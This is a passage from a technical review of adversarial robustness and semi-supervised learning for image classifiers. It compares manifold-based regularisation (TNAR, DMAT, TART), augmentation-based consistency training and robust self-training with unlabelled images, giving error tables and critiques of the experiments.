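| Training | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 4.28 | 13.15 |
| Tangent term only (VAE) | 5.62 | 13.87 |
| Normal term only (VAE) | 4.05 | 15.91 |
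| TNAR (VAE) | 3.80 | 12.06 |
| TNAR (localized GAN) | 4.03 | 12.76 |

With shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, TNAR had an error of 8.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.55% for VAT. The gap on SVHN was smaller, at 3.74% compared with 3.86%. These were the lowest errors that Yu and colleagues knew of in 2018, but they are now mainly of historical interest. TNAR had a larger lead on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, 12.39% compared with 14.87%, but that comparison is unfair because the small VAT network had no entropy term.

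The combination beat both single terms on both datasets, which is the best evidence that the two searches have different effects. It is less clear how much of TNAR's lead over VAT comes from the geometry, because Miyato and colleagues whitened the CIFAR-10 images and Yu and colleagues did not, and because TNAR also has two perturbations per image and two radii to tune. The comparison does not include a control with two ordinary VAT penalties of different radii, which would have separated the effect of the manifold from the effect of the extra regularisation.

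The normal term excludes at most one direction, so on its own it should behave much like VAT. It does on SVHN, where its error is 4.05% against VAT's 4.28%, but on CIFAR-10 it is nearly three points worse. The cause may be the lack of whitening or the radius, which Yu and colleagues list only for the two terms together.

On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, TNAR with a VAE had an error rate of 23.35% with 100 labels, compared with 27.69% for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 12.86% and 14.51%. The tangent term alone also did better than VAT, but the normal term alone did worse.

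All these figures are error rates on unaltered test images. Yu and colleagues do not report accuracy under any attack. Their normal term is meant to resist noise that is independent of the image, whereas an attacker tailors the change to the image and the network. They also chose the radii based on accuracy on unaltered images. The tangent radius of 5 on CIFAR-10 is ten times the usual L2 attack radius.

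### Radii that follow no pattern

If the three assumptions were the whole explanation, we would expect the tangent radius to be the larger of the two, because labels should stay the same over longer distances along the manifold than across it. Yu and colleagues drew both radii at random between 0.05 and 20 and kept the pair that did best on held-out labelled images. The table shows some of the pairs they chose.

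| Dataset and labels | Generative model | Tangent radius | Normal radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | VAE | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | VAE | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| FashionMNIST, 100 | VAE | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| FashionMNIST, 100 | Localized GAN | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| FashionMNIST, 1,000 | VAE | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| FashionMNIST, 1,000 | Localized GAN | 20.0 | 0.5 |

The tangent radius is five times the normal radius on CIFAR-10 and one tenth of the normal radius on SVHN. On FashionMNIST with 100 labels, changing the generative model moves the ratio of tangent to normal radius from 40 to 1/40, with the same images and labels. A tangent step of 20 is also far too long to follow the manifold, since two FashionMNIST images can be at most 28 apart.

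Some of this is probably noise in the tuning. Yu and colleagues held out only 100 labelled images for FashionMNIST, so an error rate of about 23% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and many pairs of radii would have looked equally good. They held out 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on those datasets the term with the larger radius also does better when used alone. This suggests that the useful directions differ between datasets, and anyone using TNAR on new data would have to search for both radii again.

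### How much depends on the generative model

TNAR's performance is limited by how well it estimates the manifold. The VAE gave lower errors than the localized GAN in every comparison, even though the GAN produced more detailed images. Yu and colleagues suspect that variety matters more than detail, because a generator with more varied output offers more directions to explore, but they did not test this. When they examined the perturbations, the tangent ones were concentrated on the edges of objects, while the normal ones resembled noise spread over the whole picture, so the VAE's tangents seem to capture something about the content of the images.

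In *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) dropped TNAR's normal term. Their method, LVAT, finds the change to an image's latent code that alters the prediction most, decodes the changed code, and compares the predictions for the decoded and original images. The resulting change to the image can follow the curve of the manifold, whereas TNAR takes a straight step along a tangent. They report lower errors than VAT on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

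When LVAT uses a VAE, part of the difference it measures comes from reconstruction error rather than the perturbation, because a VAE does not reconstruct images exactly. Osada and colleagues also tried Glow, an invertible network that reconstructs images perfectly. But Glow's code has as many coordinates as the image has pixel values, so the search is no longer confined to a lower-dimensional surface. A gain with Glow is therefore evidence for measuring distance in a learned code, but much weaker evidence for separating tangent from normal directions.

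*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) also estimates tangent vectors from a decoder, by changing the code slightly and taking the difference between the decoded images, but uses them in adversarial training.

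## Does knowing the data manifold help against attacks?

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, a classifier could be smooth everywhere along the manifold and still be easy to attack. In experiments, training against changes along the manifold improves clean accuracy but leaves a network with almost no accuracy under PGD. Knowledge of the manifold has been more useful when added to ordinary adversarial training, where it mainly helps recover clean accuracy.

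### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

For most datasets, researchers can't directly test whether knowing the manifold helps, because the manifold is unknown. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) therefore introduces FONTS, a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. Six numbers describe the transformation, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values.

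Stutz and colleagues attacked a classifier at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, then looked for the point on the data manifold closest to each adversarial example. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image with its 50 nearest neighbours.

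This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack unrelated to the manifold would also leave it at nearly a right angle. In 784 dimensions, a random direction has only about $\sqrt{6/784} \approx 9\%$ of its length along a six-dimensional manifold, which corresponds to an angle of 85°.

The same problem affects an experiment in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018). They trained networks to separate two concentric circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The codimension is the dimension of the space minus that of the manifold. The table compares the share of FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal directions with the share expected from random directions.

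| Codimension | FGSM | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the perturbations are clearly biased toward the normal directions. But the other circle also lies in a normal direction, so even an ideal classifier would have gradients pointing that way. At codimension 500, the perturbations are slightly less perpendicular to the manifold than chance would predict.

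A better test is to restrict the directions an attack can take. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, estimated tangent spaces with an autoencoder and ran PGD either only along them or only perpendicular to them. The perpendicular attacks needed much smaller changes than the tangent attacks and only slightly larger changes than unrestricted PGD. On CIFAR-10, a tangent attack turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, while the perpendicular attack added what looked like noise.

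Shamir and colleagues explain this by describing training in two phases. The decision boundary first moves close to the whole manifold, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's output changes steeply in directions perpendicular to the manifold, but this also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a small perturbation. In this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples.

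The number of directions could explain part of the result even if the decision boundary has no dimples. If a classifier were equally sensitive in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, an attack limited to 128 of them would have to move the image about $\sqrt{3072/128} \approx 4.9$ times as far as an unrestricted attack. With or without dimples, most of the danger under a norm limit comes from perturbations that leave the manifold.

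However, a model can also be vulnerable to attacks that stay on the data manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a synthetic dataset of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where the codimension is only 1. It proves an upper bound on the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake, which holds for any model with a given error rate. Even a model with a very small error rate therefore has mistakes close to most points, and these mistakes can lie on the spheres themselves.

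### Why protecting the training images may not be enough

High codimension also makes it harder to cover the neighbourhood of the manifold with training data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider an attacker who can start from any point on the manifold and move by up to $\epsilon$. A robust classifier must then be correct everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the manifold, but adversarial training only covers points within $\epsilon$ of a training image.

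Suppose a point lies $0.99\epsilon$ straight off the manifold, and the closest training image is $0.2\epsilon$ to the side. Its distance from that image is $\sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.2^2}\,\epsilon \approx 1.01\epsilon$, so it is in the tube but outside the ball. In high dimensions almost all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, where this happens easily. For a two-dimensional manifold in a space of $d$ dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound on the share of the tube that $n$ balls cover becomes

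$$\frac{2}{d}\cdot\frac{n\,\pi\epsilon^2}{\text{area of the manifold}} .$$

If $d = 3{,}072$ and the training images are dense enough for the second factor to equal 1, the balls cover at most 1/1,536 of the tube.

In an experiment with two parallel planes, adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable to perturbations smaller than the training radius, and became more vulnerable as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no mistakes with 450. The region closest to each training point extends far in the directions perpendicular to the planes, so these regions cover the tube around the planes well.

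The volume bound describes the worst case, since it allows the classifier to behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks keep some of their robustness on new images, as their robust accuracy on test sets shows. The planes also suit nearest neighbours better than photographs do, because pixel distance is a poor guide to a photograph's class.

### Mistakes along the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also attacked along the manifold. They trained a separate generative model for each class, which was meant to keep the true label from changing. They then changed an image's latent code to raise the classifier's loss and decoded the result. A successful attack finds a plausible image that the classifier misclassifies, such as an 8 without its tail.

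Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except for networks with adversarial training. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation. The two are closely related but not identical, because test error measures how common mistakes are, while an attack needs only one mistake near the original image.

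Training on the on-manifold examples reduced the test error most on FONTS, particularly with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. Searching instead for the most damaging shifts, rotations and other known transformations restored the benefit on both datasets. The approach is therefore sound, but its benefit depends heavily on how well the manifold is known.

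Small errors in the estimated directions can matter because the classifier may be much steeper across the manifold than along it. Suppose its slope is 1 along the manifold and 10 across it, and the estimated tangent is tilted by 10°. The slope in the estimated direction is then $\cos 10° + 10 \sin 10° \approx 2.7$, and an attack meant to follow the manifold would get most of its effect from leaving it. Conversely, the estimate can miss some directions in which real images vary, so that natural changes count as off-manifold. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder may have included too many directions, which would make on-manifold attacks look easier than they are.

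### Training against both kinds of attack

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, avoided estimation error by changing the data. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest generator output they could find. The new images lie exactly on the generator's manifold, though that manifold only approximates the manifold of photographs.

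Their method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), adds the losses under two attacks. With $G$ for the generator and $z$ for an image's code, it minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(G(z)+\delta,\, y\big) \;+\; \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} \ell\big(G(z+\zeta),\, y\big).$$

The first attack changes pixels by up to 4/255, and the second changes the code by up to 0.02. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50. Each test attack runs for 50 steps.

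| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Code attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Both (DMAT) | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Training against code attacks alone produced the best clean accuracy of the four methods but no useful robustness to pixel attacks. Even perfect knowledge of the manifold therefore doesn't protect against pixel attacks if training uses only examples on the manifold. Ordinary adversarial training has the opposite weakness, with only 7.23% accuracy under code attacks.

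DMAT's clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy under the pixel attack was one point lower. It also did better against attacks that neither method had trained on, with 31.78% accuracy instead of 19.76% under an attack that adds fog, and 51.36% instead of 41.98% under an L2 attack. Some of the improvement may come from training on two attacked versions of every image. Lin and colleagues did not include a control with two pixel attacks, and they did not use AutoAttack.

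They also tested the networks on the original photographs, which lie off the generator's manifold. DMAT's accuracy under the pixel attack fell from 37.86% to 34.63%, while ordinary adversarial training's fell only from 38.88% to 37.32%. DMAT kept most of its lead in clean accuracy, with 74.72% against 71.08% for ordinary adversarial training, so the approximation seems to reduce DMAT's robustness to pixel attacks more than its clean accuracy.

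### Choosing which images to attack

TART (tangent direction guided adversarial training) uses the data manifold to decide which training images to attack. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li propose TART and argue that perturbations with a large component normal to the manifold distort the decision boundary and lower clean accuracy.

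1. Train an autoencoder on the images. On CIFAR-10 its code has 128 coordinates.
2. For each image, vary one code coordinate at a time and decode the results. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these decoded images vary most. The 128 directions together span the estimated tangent space.
3. During training, attack every image in the batch with PGD and compute the length of each perturbation's projection onto the tangent space.
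4. Train on the attacked image if this length is at least the batch median, and on the clean image otherwise.

If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the tangent directions and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the length in step 3 is

$$\big\|A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top \delta\big\|_2 .$$

TART computes the two matrices for each image before training and stores them. Training then takes 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, the matrices take up about 157 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Storing an orthonormal basis of each tangent space instead would take half as much space.

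Storing the tangent spaces also rules out random crops and mirrored copies, because each altered image would need its own tangent space. The table compares TART with standard adversarial training, both trained without these altered images. The radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 81.53 | 37.06 | 35.89 |
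| CIFAR-10 | TART | 83.47 | 37.72 | 36.58 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 49.94 | 26.50 | 25.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TART | 53.19 | 26.56 | 25.11 |

TART's robustness holds up under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy improves by two to three points. But both CIFAR-10 networks are weak by current standards. Ten-step PGD training by You and Lee reached 48.33% under AutoAttack at the same radius. The lack of shifted and mirrored copies of the training images probably explains much of the gap. It is unclear whether TART would improve a stronger baseline.

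It is also unclear how much the tangent spaces contribute. TART replaces half of the attacked images with clean ones, which could raise clean accuracy no matter which half is replaced, and the CIFAR-10 experiments have no control that picks the half at random. With a code of only 64 coordinates, which should give a poorer estimate of the tangent space, clean accuracy was still 83.13%, so most of the gain remained. Robust accuracy fell back to 35.85%, about the same as for standard training.

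The best evidence that the geometry matters comes from artificial data on a hemisphere, where the tangent space is known exactly. Yi, Lai and Li compared TART with a reversed version that attacks the images whose perturbations have the smallest tangent parts. TART did better on both clean and attacked data in every setting. With four classes in 100 dimensions and a radius of 0.03, for example, it reached 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version. The choice of images therefore matters here, but a large tangent part may only be a sign that an image is close to another class. If so, a method that measured that closeness directly might work as well.

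Their theoretical argument adds little. It bounds the difference between a classifier's error rates on clean and adversarial data by four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below a quarter. If clean images lie exactly on a manifold and adversarial images lie off it, the distance is at its maximum of 1, however small the perturbations' components normal to the manifold are.

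### Does TART leave the normal directions undefended?

An attacker in a norm ball can use directions normal to the data manifold, so a defence that ignores them should fail, as training on code attacks did. By contrast, TNAR's objective includes a penalty meant for changes across the manifold. TART seems to be one of the methods that avoid normal directions, yet it stays robust.

This is probably because TART selects whole perturbations without removing their normal parts. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the angle between a perturbation and the estimated tangent space averaged 74° and was never below 57°. Even at 57°, the normal part is 84% as long as the whole perturbation, so every attacked image that TART trains on would still contain a large change in the normal directions. The angles may be smaller in a robust network, but they would have to be much smaller before TART stopped training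 against normal changes.

The average angle also shows roughly what each kind of smoothing could achieve. If the gradient makes the same 74° angle with the tangent space, entirely removing its tangent part would leave an L2 attacker with $\sin 74° \approx 96\%$ of the original first-order effect, while removing its normal part would leave $\cos 74° \approx 28\%$. The normal directions therefore matter much more for defending against small norm-bounded attacks, even if the tangent directions matter more for clean accuracy.

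This estimate also depends on the autoencoder. A random direction would make an angle of about 78° with a 128-dimensional tangent space, so the measured perturbations were slightly more tangential than chance. A larger code would make them look more tangential even if the classifier stayed the same.

### What if the data are too sparse for a manifold?

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study classifiers for which tangent directions may have no useful meaning. They call a dataset sparse, relative to a type of model, if the model can change its loss on one example without changing its loss on the others. A classifier is normal-aligned if every row of its Jacobian at a training image $x$ is a multiple of $x$. Despite the name, the direction of $x$ need not be perpendicular to the data manifold. Multiplying a photograph by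 a constant makes it brighter or darker, which is arguably a change along the manifold.

Near $x$, one can approximate the classifier by a linear model. For a wrong class, let $w$ be the difference between the correct class's row of the Jacobian and the wrong class's row, and let $\beta$ be the difference between their constant terms. The L2 distance from $x$ to the boundary between the two classes is

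$$\frac{w \cdot x + \beta}{\|w\|_2} \;\le\; \|x\|_2 + \frac{|\beta|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The first term of the fraction is largest when $w$ points along $x$. Walker and colleagues exclude constant classifiers by limiting the ratio $|\beta|/\|w\|_2$, and prove that under this limit a normal-aligned classifier has the greatest possible robustness.

The result concerns the linear model, not the full network. No real network stays linear over a distance as large as the L2 length of an image, which is about 28 for a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, more than 50 times the usual attack radius. The more useful lesson is that the ideal classifier in this theory ignores every small change perpendicular to the image, whether or not the change follows a manifold. That supports penalising sensitivity broadly, and the method Walker and colleagues derive penalises the norm of the Jacobian, together with the constant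 terms.

However, when Walker and colleagues combined a Jacobian penalty with PGD training and weight decay in a test on 1,000 MNIST images, a heavy penalty pushed the Jacobians to zero and severely damaged the network's performance. On tabular data, a kernel method designed to be more normal-aligned reduced the success rate of PGD attacks from 71.6% to 68.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%. The average alignment rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, where 1 is perfect, so the experiment is a weak test of the theory.

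The value of estimating tangent directions may therefore depend on how densely the training data cover the manifold. In an experiment on part of MNIST, alignment decreased as Walker and colleagues added more altered copies of the images, which suggests that such copies move training out of the sparse regime. TART cannot use these copies, so it lacks one of the main ways to make the data dense enough for its tangent spaces to be meaningful.

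## What does unlabelled data add to robustness?

A penalty that compares two predictions needs no labels, so a defender can apply it to as many images as they can collect. This helps a lot when labels are scarce. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels, adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 32.5% to 54.1%, using methods closely related to VAT. Meanwhile, researchers who wanted low error from few labels, VAT's original purpose, moved on to large random changes to the images, such as rotations and colour shifts.

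### One assumption, two goals

Unlabelled images can help only if their positions carry information about their labels. The usual assumption, called the cluster assumption, is that images of one class form dense groups. Labels should then rarely change between nearby images, and the decision boundary should run through regions with few images. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes VAT's version, in which all points in a small ball around an image share its label. Robustness penalties likewise assume that the label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball.

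Low error still doesn't guarantee robustness, because the boundary can pass very close to a correctly classified image. Robustness requires the boundary to stay at least $\epsilon$ away from the image in every direction, including directions in which real images never differ.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same 500,000 unlabelled images. Ordinary training gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while robust training gave 89.7% and 62.5%. Unlabelled images therefore don't make a network robust without a robust training objective.

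### From small perturbations to strong augmentation

Consistency training penalises a network when its prediction for an unlabelled image $u$ differs from its prediction for an altered copy $\hat u$. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, add this term to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat u}\Big[-\sum_k p_k(u)\,\log p_k(\hat u)\Big].$$

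Training treats $p(u)$ as fixed, so the term differs from VAT's KL divergence only by a constant. The important difference is how the two methods choose $\hat u$. VAT searches a small ball for the worst point, while UDA, Xie and colleagues' method, applies random transformations from a fixed list, such as rotating or shearing the image and changing its colours or contrast.

*MixMatch* (2019) altered images only with mild shifts and mirroring, but it averaged the predictions for several altered copies of each image and also trained on blends of two images. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) simplified the approach to three steps.

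1. Shift or mirror the unlabelled image slightly and compute the prediction.
2. If the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.95, use it as the label. Otherwise, ignore the image in this update.
3. Distort the image heavily and train the network to predict that label.

The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in percent from *RegMixMatch* (2024), which extends FixMatch with blended images. All the methods use the same small network design.

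| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 74.66 | 41.03 | 10.51 |
| MixMatch | 36.19 | 13.63 | 6.66 |
| UDA | 10.62 | 5.16 | 4.29 |
| FixMatch | 7.47 | 4.86 | 4.21 |
| RegMixMatch | 4.24 | 4.21 | 3.38 |

Ordinary training with all 50,000 labels has an error of 4.62%, so the last three methods do slightly better with 8% of the labels. Some of that lead may come from the augmentation itself. Xie and colleagues found that their random transformations also reduce the error when every image has a label, from 5.36% to 4.23%.

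### Why augmentation replaced the worst-case change

To test the role of augmentation, Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's heavy distortions with VAT's perturbations and left the rest of the method unchanged. With 250 labels, the error rose from 5.07% to 32.26%, close to VAT's 36.03%. Nearly all of FixMatch's advantage over VAT therefore depends on the distortions.

The strength of the distortions matters too. With 4,000 labels, UDA's error was 10.94% when it only cropped and mirrored images, 5.43% when it blanked out a random patch, and 4.32% with the full list of transformations.

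Xie and colleagues explain this with a graph. Each possible image is a node, and an edge joins two images if augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentation never changes the true class, one label is enough for a whole connected component. Let $P_i$ be the probability that a random image falls in component $i$. With $m$ labelled images, the chance that a new image belongs to a component without any label is

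$$\sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m .$$

With ten equally large components and 40 randomly chosen labels, the chance that a given component contains no label is $0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%$. With 1,000 components it is 96%, and reducing it to 2% takes about 4,000 labels. Large changes join more images, leaving fewer components. VAT's small balls join very few images, since most CIFAR-10 images are at least 4 from their nearest neighbour in L2 distance. The graph is an idealisation, because no rotation turns a photograph of one dog into a photograph of another, but it explains why the size of the change matters so much when labels are scarce.

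It is less clear whether the altered images need to look real. Xie and colleagues argue that they do, and that VAT's perturbations contain high-frequency artefacts that real images lack. Sohn and colleagues think their distorted images almost certainly lie outside the distribution of real ones, and cite evidence that this helps. Both accounts fit a simpler requirement, that the change be large but leave the class recognisable.

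Data augmentation requires knowing which changes to an input preserve its class, and a list of such changes for photographs is no use for text or speech. VAT needs no such list. Augmentation also does little for robustness. Carmon and colleagues added two strong augmentation schemes to robust training on labelled CIFAR-10 images and found essentially no improvement over their baselines.

### What pretrained models changed

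Large pretrained models have since reduced the need for unlabelled images in ordinary classification. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. With few labels, a linear classifier on the unchanged networks already reached 85.0% and 91.7% on CIFAR-10. They therefore chose six harder tasks, such as grading retinal photographs and classifying satellite images, each with two numbers of labels.

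The next table shows the models' accuracy in percent after fine-tuning with LoRA, averaged over the 12 settings. SoftMatch is similar to FixMatch but gives uncertain labels less weight instead of discarding them.

| Training | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 55.7 | 56.0 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 47.6 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 50.2 |
| Self-training with several models | 60.5 | 61.2 |

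FixMatch did worse than training on the labelled images alone, and SoftMatch helped only with CLIP. The best results came from self-training, a much older method. Several fine-tuned models vote on a label for each unlabelled image, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model then trains on those labels. Part of the gain comes from combining two pretrained models. When all the voting models were versions of DINOv2, the average was 56.7%, hardly better than using the labelled images alone.

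*Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) continues this work on adapting pretrained models. Self-training had already become important in robustness research in 2019, for a different reason.

### Why robustness takes more images than accuracy

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noticed that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit its whole training set even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. They suspected that 50,000 training images were too few, and used a simple model to show how too little data could cause this gap.

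The model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An image is $x = y\mu$ plus random noise, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector with $d$ entries and length $\sqrt d$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. A learner can estimate $\mu$ by averaging $n$ labelled images,

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i ,$$

and classify a new image by the sign of $w \cdot x$. Each entry of $w$ is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

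Suppose that $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 5$, every entry of $\mu$ is 1 or −1, and the learner has a single labelled image. Each entry of $w$ is then mostly noise, but over 10,000 coordinates the signal adds up while the noise largely cancels. The score $y\,w \cdot x$ of a new image averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

An L-infinity attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Here the errors in $w$ don't cancel, because the attacker matches the sign of every entry, noise included. At $\epsilon = 0.4$ the attack lowers the score by about 16,300, more than enough to flip the answer for nearly every image. With 25 labelled images, the errors are only a fifth as large, so the attack lowers the score by about 4,700 and the classifier is robust.

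The learner needs the error $\sigma/\sqrt n$ to be small compared with $1/\epsilon$, which takes on the order of $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$ images. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow as $d^{1/4}$. One image is then enough for 1% error in any dimension, but robustness takes on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ images. They also proved that any learning method needs at least $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ images, up to a constant factor.

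The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every pixel is either 1 or −1, rounding each pixel before classifying the image removes the gap. Schmidt and colleagues see this as one reason MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. The theory doesn't give the number of photographs a real network needs.

### Why the extra images need no labels

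In this model, the extra images only average out the noise in $w$, and approximate labels are enough for that. Suppose a first classifier labels the unlabelled images and gets 90% of them right. The correct labels contribute $0.9\mu$ to the average and the wrong ones $-0.1\mu$, which leaves roughly $0.8\mu$ plus noise. Shortening the vector without changing its direction doesn't change the classifier, and adding more images reduces the noise.

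Carmon and colleagues proved that a learner with enough unlabelled images can reach high robust accuracy with only as many labels as ordinary accuracy requires. It needs only a constant factor more images than it would if all of them were labelled. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this result with a single labelled image in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion.

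Irrelevant images increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only half of the unlabelled images belong to either class, Carmon and colleagues' bound requires twice as many relevant images as when all of them do, and so four times as many images in total.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the argument into a training method for neural networks.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
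2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on all the images with a robust loss.

The first classifier doesn't need to be robust, because it only sees unaltered images. For the third step they used the TRADES loss,

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The second term is VAT's penalty with an L-infinity ball and a multi-step search.

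The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most of its images fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 best matches for each CIFAR-10 class. They removed any images close to a test image.

The resulting network reached 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for a published TRADES network trained without the extra images. The TRADES network's clean accuracy was also lower, at 84.9%. Both robust accuracies are the lowest under several gradient attacks, which predate AutoAttack. With 100,000 unlabelled images, the gain was about half as large. When Carmon and colleagues kept the 500,000 unlabelled images but removed most of the CIFAR-10 labels, 8,000 labels were enough to beat robust training on all 50,000 labelled images alone.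 An adaptation of VAT to the same task did three to six points worse than robust self-training.

SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, so it can be used to compare training with and without the extra labels. At a perturbation size of 4/255, training on the 73,000 core images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%. The extra images are easier than the core set, so the first classifier probably labelled most of them correctly. Labels might matter more on a harder dataset.

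### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of using unlabelled images. The online version applies only the second term of the TRADES loss to these images, so it penalises changes in the network's current prediction. The fixed version gives each image a label from an ordinary classifier, as robust self-training does, and then applies plain adversarial training.

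The online and fixed-label versions were both tested on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and up to 32,000 unlabelled images, against perturbations of up to 8/255. With all the unlabelled images, the online version raised robust accuracy by 12.9 points over the best training method that didn't use them, and beat an adapted version of VAT by 6.4 points. Fixed labels did clearly better, perhaps because they also tell the network which class to predict. Combining the two gave 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 55.5% when all 36,000 images had true labels, so the unlabelled images provided about 94% of the gain that the same images would have provided with labels.

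The fixed labels can be quite inaccurate without greatly reducing robustness. Robust accuracy barely changed as the ordinary classifier's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. When Uesato and colleagues replaced half of the labels with random wrong ones, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. They infer that the unlabelled images mainly help the network learn to keep its prediction stable around each image, which it can do even if the prediction is wrong.

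Adding images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set gave smaller gains. The table gives accuracy in percent at a perturbation size of 8/255. The MultiTargeted attack aims at each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Layers | Unlabelled images | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 34 | None | 84.92 | 57.11 | 52.58 |
| Combined method | 34 | 200,000 | 85.85 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
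| Combined method | 34 | 500,000 | 78.34 | 58.04 | 48.99 |
| Combined method | 106 | 200,000 | 86.46 | 63.65 | 56.30 |

With the same network, adding 200,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy by five points under the weaker attack and by less than one under the stronger. The deeper network gained 3.7 points under the stronger attack, but there is no equally deep TRADES network to compare it with, so some of that gain may come from depth alone. Carmon and colleagues' seven-point gain might also have been smaller under the stronger attack.

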